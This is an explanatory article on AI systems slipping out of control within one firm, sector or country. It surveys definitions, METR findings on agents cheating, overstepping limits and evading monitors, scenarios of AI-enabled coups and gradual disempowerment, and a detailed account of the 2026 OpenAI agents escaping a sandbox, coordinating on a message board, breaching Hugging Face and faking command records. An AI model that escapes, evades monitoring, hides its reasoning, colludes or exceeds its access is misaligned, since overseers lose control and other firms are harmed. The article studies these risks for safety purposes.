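# Losing control of AI in one firm, sector or country

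## What it means to lose control in one place

In AI research, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Most writing on the subject is about humanity as a whole losing control. A loss of control is local when it affects only one firm, economic sector or country, while people elsewhere still direct their own AI systems and institutions.

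Most of the systems in question are agents. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act on computers as well as answer questions. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. "In one place" is therefore a looser phrase than it sounds, because the same weights can be in several data centres at once, and switching off one data centre does not stop a copy running in another.

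Three invented cases show who loses what.

A software company might run several thousand AI agents that write, test and install its code. If the agents start restoring every permission within minutes of engineers revoking it, and managers soon cannot tell what is running on the company's machines, the company has lost control of its computers and codebase. Its customers and rivals have not yet lost control of anything, and the utility that powers its data centre can still cut off the electricity.

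In a regional electricity market, every utility lets agents trade power and schedule its plants. The agents respond to one another faster than any dispatcher can follow, output swings, and the utilities long ago laid off the staff who scheduled plants by hand. The people who run the grid have lost control of when plants start and stop. Operators of neighbouring grids still direct their own systems. So do the region's banks, hospitals and telephone companies, although their power is unreliable.

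Suppose a government has spent ten years moving its tax collection, customs and public payments over to AI agents. The agents now work towards targets that no minister set, and too few officials remain to do the work without them. The ministers have lost control of the administration, but foreign governments still control their own, along with the other ends of the data cables, bank transfers and trade routes that lead into the country.

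### Two definitions

Whether events like these count as loss of control depends on the definition, and two definitions carry the most official weight. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary guide to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for severe scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It treats these scenarios as different in kind from today's cases of AI systems doing things that their users did not intend.

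In 2025 a coding system deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to make no changes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that this fits a literal reading of the Code's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It does not fit the Safety Report's definition, because control was easy to regain. They used the report's 2025 edition, where the wording was "no clear path to regaining control". That left unclear whether losing control would count if recovery were hard but possible. Under the 2026 wording, it counts if recovery is extremely costly.

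Stix and colleagues also doubt that the drafters of the Code were thinking of deleted databases, because a systemic risk under the Code must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. This test fits local losses of control poorly, since the software company above could be entirely unable to direct its own machines without affecting the Union market.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, instead define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what their system does. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the loosest usage covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails. The narrow definition is more useful here because it ties the term to what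 it would take to get control back, which outsiders have to weigh before they cut off a firm or a country. Milder cases are better described in more specific terms, such as a malfunction or a breach of instructions.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Between a deleted database and the end of human rule there is a great deal of room. Stix and colleagues divide it along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which takes in both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever process it has already set off. They then distinguish three degrees:

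- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

From 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, they collected passages that traced in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome. They kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions in governance documents, including the Code and the Safety Report. That left 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost, either from published figures or from a rough calculation. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others are two disruptions of critical infrastructure,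 two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

Stix and colleagues took the line between deviation and bounded loss from the United States' 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. All 12 scenarios were above that line, the least costly at $30 billion, and they infer that researchers who write about loss of control do not mean the kind of events already seen by 2025. Eight scenarios fell in the bounded range, and the four extinction scenarios fell in the strict range.

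The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their method. The literature seldom gives enough detail to cost persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. They converted each cost to a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $550 trillion at the top of the scale. A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62 on both axes. Every scenario must therefore lie on the diagonal, so the graph cannot show an event that costs little but is almost impossible to stop, or one that is ruinous but over in a day.

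Local losses could easily be of those kinds. A firm might fail for years to remove rogue agents from its systems and still lose far less than $1.4 billion. The threshold is also American, so a small island state could lose most of a year's output to a failure of its AI systems and the loss would still count as a deviation on this scale. The three degrees are useful terms, but the boundary between the lower two should not be used to judge whether a local case is serious.

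A loss of control is "bounded" if people can eventually end the harm, and "local" if the harm stays within one firm, sector or country. The two are easy to confuse, but a loss can be one without being the other. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and recovery is slow. If those hospitals and ports were on four continents, the loss would be bounded but not local. If the country with the runaway tax agents never got its administration back, while its neighbours carried on as before, the loss would be local but not bounded. It would not fit any of the three degrees, since strict loss requires harm to humanity as a whole and bounded loss requires that people can still interrupt the harm.

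A local loss of control can also spread. Stix and colleagues note that a strict loss, which by definition reaches every nation, could start with events in only one or a few.

### Adversarial and accidental loss

How people can respond to a loss of control depends a good deal on how it happened. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, because no response plan would help, and divides the extremely costly ones into two kinds. In an adversarial loss, such as the software company's, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental loss, such as the electricity market's, control is lost for structural reasons: agents interact too fast for anyone to oversee them, they compete automatically for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity until it runs out, or people come to depend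 on AI so heavily that they lose the skills to manage without it.

The distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control changes the response because an adversary adapts. If engineers close one route, the system may look for another, and if they restore its access too soon, they lose control again. A runaway interaction has no such aim, and Gruetzemacher writes that its dynamics "cease when systemic coupling is broken". For example, trading agents stop reacting to one another's bids when they can no longer see them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers with a quick reset for accidental losses, and increasingly severe measures for adversarial ones, which responders keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

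This argument works well for interactions and less well for dependence, which Gruetzemacher also counts as accidental. Disconnecting the agents that collect a country's taxes stops the agents, but it also stops tax collection if the officials who could have done it by other means have left. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether to include dependence. The loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves out over-reliance, which it treats as passive loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both.

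The two kinds may be hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. Gruetzemacher describes AI systems so deeply embedded in infrastructure that their coordination resembles adversarial action, even though it arises from complexity alone. Responders who mistake an adversary for a feedback loop may reset a circuit breaker too early and restore the adversary's access. The opposite mistake can keep systems shut down for days when a short pause might have been enough.

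### Whose control, and at what level

In each of the invented cases, somebody had lost control and somebody else had not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on this distinction. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. In one everyday example, a delivery driver steals his load and drives it over the state line. The driver is fully in control, but the company has lost control because its goal was to deliver the parcels.

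Control can be lost at three nested scales: individuals, coordinated groups (anything from a small firm to a nation-state) and humanity. It can be lost at a lower scale and kept at a higher one. The *Titanic* would have stayed afloat if the iceberg had opened only four of its watertight compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Similarly, a delivery company can replace one lost truck, but an earthquake that stops most of its drivers may leave it unable to deliver anything on time.

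This means that a country that loses control of AI in one sector has not itself lost control as long as its government can still set goals and reach them, for instance by keeping hospitals running on generators while engineers retake the grid. It also means that whether a loss is local depends on who is affected. The ministers of the country with the runaway administration would hardly consider their loss local.

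However, the definition is too broad to serve as a threshold. Chin and colleagues hold that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts things people rely on, as when courts are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. By that standard, as they say themselves, loss of control has been possible for a long time. Their point about who loses control and at what level still holds without the definition, and it fits an analysis of a single firm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, takes the standpoint of AI developers and their executives, and includes the loss of human control over internal infrastructure or the codebase in its list of unacceptable losses.

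### Outages and coups

An ordinary outage can stop more hospitals and trains than many local losses of control would. But in an outage, someone is still in charge of the system and knows, or can find out, how to restore it. Gruetzemacher uses the term "sub-LOC" for the most similar case, in which oversight has weakened or partly failed but a straightforward path to full control remains. An outage becomes a local loss of control when no such path remains, either because the AI agents no longer follow instructions or because nobody can run the service without them.

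A coup is different because people still control the AI systems. If a faction uses obedient AI systems to seize a state, the lawful government and the citizens lose control of their country to the plotters, but the Safety Report's definition of loss of control requires the systems to be outside anyone's control. Chin and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a government uses AI to strengthen its hold on power at the people's expense. The losing side may be no better off than if they had lost control to machines, but outsiders can still bargain with the people in charge, impose sanctions on them or arrest them.

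A deliberate act can still lead to a loss of control. The Safety Report allows for the possibility that someone deliberately instructs an AI system to undermine human control, and the Singapore Consensus counts the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as another way to lose control. The coup would become a loss of control if the plotters' own agents stopped obeying them after the seizure and nobody could regain control of the agents without ruinous losses.

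## How a firm, a sector or a country loses control of its AI

### A firm that runs on its own agents

Companies that develop AI are probably the firms most exposed to a loss of control, because they give their agents so much to do. Their agents write code, run jobs on the company's computers and help to monitor other agents. An employee who starts an agent often gives it all of the employee's own permissions so that it does not keep stopping to ask for approval. Such a firm is likely to lose track first of which agents are running and what they are doing, and this can happen while nearly every machine still responds to its commands.

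METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has tried to find out how close firms are to that point. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), and told METR how staff used and monitored agents. METR also ran its own tests and drew on public evidence. It then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well one would withstand the company's defences.

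The agents' capabilities were uneven. METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), says they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. An agent could seize roughly as much computing power as was available to the employee it worked for, enough to run about one copy of a frontier model.

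METR found that AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Another task required the same model to use an older AI model, but the account for it had no credit left, so it found a free model online and used that instead. 80,000 Hours thinks the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment is to complete a task, because more computing power would make it more likely to succeed.

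The most direct evidence on opportunity comes from the same researcher, David Rein, who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring his notes, whereas a model has to plan in a chain of thought that monitors can read. METR judges that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes. Rein estimated that a hostile model trying to achieve anything substantial would give itself away within days, or at most weeks.

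METR concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. By the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, this is a breach but some way short of a loss of control, because the firm has a clear way to regain control. But that is true only if somebody orders the investigation and the investigators have records and tools that the agents have not altered.

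If the report errs, it probably errs in the companies' favour. Any company could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible and not very relevant to its assessment. The companies could remove non-public information about themselves from the public report, but they could not veto it, and METR stands by its conclusions.

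A bigger problem is the age of METR's exercise. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it had published no second report. It had done narrower work, some of it less reassuring. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At OpenAI, METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group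 METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

People inside the companies are more worried than that. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models. Unreleased models were also behind the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

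In the spring, METR thought monitoring would probably work because the best models needed to reason in plain language to do anything hard. Mills' sources in the Axios story say the most advanced internal models have since shown signs of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing a false account of it for whoever is monitoring them. If so, the defence that would have caught Rein has weakened. The sources are anonymous and the story gives no test results, so it is hard to tell by how much.

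OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. Anthropic's first point matters most for a local loss of control, because a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell but uses it to work on its own code protects its customers while raising the risk to itself.

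A firm's loss of control becomes hard to reverse when the agents control the means of checking on them. Engineers who want to know whether the codebase is clean have to read code that agents wrote, on machines that agents configured. Companies also tend to monitor their models with their own models. A company can test whether such a monitor reports misbehaviour by feeding it staged cases, but 80,000 Hours found that companies were not yet doing this at scale. It would be worse still if a copy of the weights got outside the company. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of.

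Outsiders have powerful ways to stop a firm. A utility can cut its electricity, a cloud provider can suspend its accounts, and a court or government can order either. But they are much less likely to know in time that they should. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on METR's findings, points out that no US federal framework required companies to submit to an independent assessment of these internal risks. Reviewers who do get access depend on the company's goodwill. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have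 vetoed publication of the review, although it redacted nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors can verify much yet. She writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that the companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

### A sector that cannot be switched off

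A software company can survive a week with everything turned off, but a power grid has to match supply to demand from one second to the next, and hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks stop soon after the electricity does. In a sector like this, the first thing lost is likely to be the skill to run the service by hand, years before anything goes wrong.

The job of dispatching electricity shows how. Dispatchers decide, minute by minute, which power plants run and how hard. Stix and colleagues offer a way to judge how much risk a utility takes on when it gives this job to an AI. They set aside the system's abilities and tendencies, because researchers do not agree on which of these would be enough for a loss of control, or at what level. They look instead at three outside factors, which the utility can see and change:

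- **Deployment context** is the use together with the place of use. A model that forecasts next week's demand and a model that gives orders to power plants may be identical and work for the same utility, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. If it fails, the harm is severe, and the grid is so complex and so fast that the fault can cascade before anyone responds.
- **Affordances** are the resources and openings through which the system can affect the world. A dispatching system needs a link to the plants' controls. It has no need of an email account, or of the ability to open cloud accounts and so obtain more computing power.
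- **Permissions** are what the system may do with its affordances. The same link to a plant can carry suggestions that a human has to confirm, or orders that take effect at once.

Their advice is to withhold any affordance that the task does not need, and then to authorise as little as possible through the ones that remain. The difficulty is that a utility has good commercial reasons to move the other way. An invented utility might go through these stages:

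| | Deployment context | Affordances | Permissions | Who takes over if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Forecasting for the planning office | Weather and meter data | Write a forecast | Nobody needs to; dispatchers schedule as before |
| Year 3 | Advising the control room | Live data from every plant as well | Propose a schedule, which a dispatcher confirms | Dispatchers who know the job but seldom do it unaided |
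| Year 6 | Dispatching | A link to plant controls and to other utilities' agents as well | Change any plant's output at once | Two supervisors who last scheduled by hand years ago |

Each step saves money, and none looks reckless compared with the one before. Stix and colleagues expect competition between firms and between states, along with the prospect of profit, to cause this kind of drift. They also think future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more access. By year 6 the utility is in what they call a state of vulnerability, in which the system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off.

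A hostile aim or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models that produced bizarre answers when a user typed certain very rare strings of characters. Asked what one such string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". The fault was unintended, and nobody knew of it until users stumbled on it. A dispatching system could fail in a similar way under some rare combination of weather and plant outages. If most utilities in the region bought the same model, those systems could all fail together in the same weather. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can happen without any link between the utilities.

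From here Stix and colleagues argue that a society in a state of vulnerability will almost certainly lose control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because any event with a fixed chance above zero will happen if people wait long enough. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, or whether it would take five years or five thousand. Airlines cannot guarantee the absence of malfunctions either, yet they have made crashes very rare. The risk also depends heavily on whether the control room can take over after a malfunction, since a malfunction falls short of a loss of control if it can.

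*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason to doubt it. Operators lose manual skills they do not use, but have to take over in the situations the automation could not handle. The two supervisors in year 6 would take over a grid that was already failing, with less practice than any dispatcher before them. More recently, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in those months, and colonoscopy is very different from grid control. But if the tool caused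 the decline, it did so within months rather than over a generation.

Lost skill also makes the sector's loss of control hard to reverse. Once the last experienced dispatchers have retired, a utility has to train new ones while keeping the AI running. A regulator who saw this coming could require regular days of manual operation, as airlines require pilots to practise for engine failure. The best reason to think this route is avoidable is that the decline is slow and visible in the staff list.

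Once control is lost, outsiders can do less for a sector than for a firm. A regulator can order the utilities to disconnect their agents but has no dispatchers to send. Neighbouring grids have dispatchers, but they would need time to learn the utilities' plants and lines. The company that supplies the model can withdraw it or restore an earlier version, which may be the quickest remedy for a malfunction. Withdrawing the model is a poor remedy when the problem is that utilities depend on it, because they would all lose their dispatching system on the same day.

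### The sudden loss of a country

A country could lose control abruptly if AI systems in its army, police or government stopped obeying the lawful authorities. The closest study, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), is about takeovers led by people. It examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy.

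Forethought argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to fund the state, and any of them can refuse. Replacing them with AI systems removes that check. It describes three ways AI could make coups easier. Leaders might have AI systems made loyal only to them. Somebody might build in a secret loyalty that no test detects and that emerges later. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

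The first of these can begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state under threat from a rival hurries to buy military robots. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots then carry out an illegal order, with no human soldiers there to refuse it.

If people use AI systems to seize power and still command them, that is a coup, not a loss of control. Some of the same weaknesses would also help an AI that serves nobody. An army without human soldiers has nobody to refuse orders, whether they come from a president or a runaway AI. Tests that cannot find a loyalty someone planted on purpose are also unlikely to find an aim that emerged by accident during training. But a president can demand that the robots obey him, override the generals and find a lawyer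 to approve it. An AI with its own aim has no such sponsor, so it has to hide that aim for the military to deploy it.

A human plot could remove that obstacle. Forethought notes that plotters might unwittingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to share their goals. Their coup could succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. The plotters would already have done the hardest part by removing everyone who could say no.

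The most serious doubt about the sudden route is whether AI is capable enough. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, which in April 2025 it described as far beyond the systems of the day. The gap has since narrowed, but in November 2026 Mills reported that even the unreleased models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Loyal or runaway robots also pose no danger to a state that has not bought them. Armies are cautious buyers, and Forethought recommends that they use several suppliers so that their forces do not all share one hidden aim. But this caution would have to hold almost everywhere, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not or did not intervene. A state that automates only a small part of its forces is therefore still at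 risk.

Once such systems hold the capital, whoever is left in the lawful government has few people to command. Any remaining human soldiers would be the first to try to retake the city. Opposition could also come from other governments and from the foreign companies that supply the systems' software, spare parts and chips, which matter for as long as the systems cannot maintain themselves.

### The slow loss of a country

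A country can lose control of its AI gradually, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions such as states and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, regardless of its constitution. That reason weakens if AI takes over the work. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices have less influence as AI systems come to shape what people read and how officials decide. These losses reinforce each other. When the economy needs fewer workers, workers have less political influence, and governments then do less to protect their place in the economy.

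The argument is about humanity as a whole, but it applies reasonably well to a single country. In the country that handed its taxes, customs and public payments to agents, citizens would probably lose their leverage first, and ministers would then lose their understanding of how these systems work. A minister could still sign an order to change how the agents assess a tax, but if nobody still knew how the assessment worked, he could only find out whether the order had any effect by asking the agents.

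Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when control was lost. That makes it hard to reverse. No single day gives a government an obvious reason to declare an emergency, and restoring human control gets harder each year as more officials leave and more of the remaining systems are built to rely on the agents. To put people back in charge of customs, the country may also have to put them back in charge of the payments and records that customs depends on.

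The evidence for the slow route is mostly argument and analogy. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them answer less to their citizens than states that live on taxes, but political scientists still dispute how much of that is due to the oil. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their survey of scenarios because it was too uncertain. A more basic objection is that agents with no goal of resisting will hand back their work when told to, so a government that wants its administration back can rehire and retrain people, though this would be painful and take a decade. People could even use the agents to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues' case therefore depends more on whether the government would want to take back control than on whether it could. The government may have come to depend on the revenue and convenience that the agents provide, and citizens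 who want the change may no longer be able to make the government act.

This objection is stronger for one country than for the world. A country whose neighbours still have human tax inspectors can see what it has given up, and it can borrow inspectors to train its own. Its citizens can also compare their lives with those of people across the border, and leave. But the neighbours face the same pressure to cut costs, and if they also start replacing their inspectors with AI a few years later, they will have fewer to lend each year.

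## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the way, they took over a customer's account at one company and a customer's application at another. The incident is the best-documented case so far of AI activity that began inside one firm, spread to others and then stopped.

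Most of the record comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents' conduct for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. It also turned off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking, to find out the most the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared service inside OpenAI's research network. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that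 OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The warnings before July

Agents had been misusing the package service for months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

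On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the alert to the test. They saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until its volume crashed the service late on 4 July.

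On 5 July responders found the break-in and took the service offline. They built a fresh copy, which erased the message board. They also withdrew the password the agents had shared and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs Wijk and colleagues studied.

OpenAI had closed the routes but had removed none of the conditions that led agents to look for them. The package service was still running, with other flaws that nobody yet knew about. The test still contained tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The research model had also gone through part of its training while the board and the internet route were open, so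 its tendency to build a board remained after the first one was erased. On 8 July agents started another, this time by writing messages as folder names. OpenAI's response comes close to the premature reset that Gruetzemacher warns of.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the message board's significance in early July. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of who knew what, because the METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover how staff handled the alerts.

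### How the agents reached other firms

The agents first reached other companies through credentials and an application that people had left exposed. On 9 July they found a leaked password for a customer's account on a storage platform that OpenAI does not name, and began keeping tools and stolen data there. The same day they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. By then the agents had a foothold at three outside companies but had not breached any of those companies' own systems.

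On Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to expose some of its secrets, including credentials for the company's live systems. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system.

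Through the message board, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and estimate that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined mainly because it might help the whole group to cheat. Readers of the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, picked out one agent that had refused to take part and had described what it found as malicious.

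Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions covers 9 to 13 July, including the first day, when the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's environment and setting up outside it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions for that day and 7,677 for 11 July, the busiest day.

The shared service let agents in separate sandboxes pool what they found. The exposed keys gave them a way into their first outside account, which they would have needed however many of them cooperated. Hugging Face could do little about either, since OpenAI ran the service and Hugging Face's own users had exposed the keys.

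The three investigators in the outside inquiry spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the events of May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

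The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of at least one command, though every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators also traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The head counts are therefore probably about right, but the conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain.

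### Discovery and clean-up

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It used AI to sift its security alerts for signs of a real intrusion, and cut the agents off on 13 July. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents had changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not whose they were. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines.

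OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about the package service. That day agents running on a different unreleased model had found signing keys and the code for using them, left by agents during the earlier attack in a part of the service that anyone on it could read. The agents that found this material used it to make themselves administrators, then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Agents also read 956 stored passwords and keys that day, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

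Shutting down the original research model on 13 July would not have prevented this, because the keys would still have been in the service for the next model to find. The agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. A responder who searched only for active intruders might have found none and declared the service clean. OpenAI therefore had to find what the agents had left behind as well as stop them.

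The link between the two investigations came out almost by accident on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, which was how OpenAI realised that the two breaches were the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This was nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and 23 days after the first security alert. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

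OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. On the first day of the clean-up, its responders had removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. They also started to rebuild the compromised cluster and removed the package service from the research environment. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

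On 29 July OpenAI found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family and shut that down too. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled access to them, it took nine days after making the link to find the last one in use. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

### What limited the harm

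OpenAI's response did not limit the damage at Hugging Face, because the last serious attack there was on 13 July and OpenAI did not make the connection until a week later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company did not know what its agents were doing at the time. The response did end the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, and claims that this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

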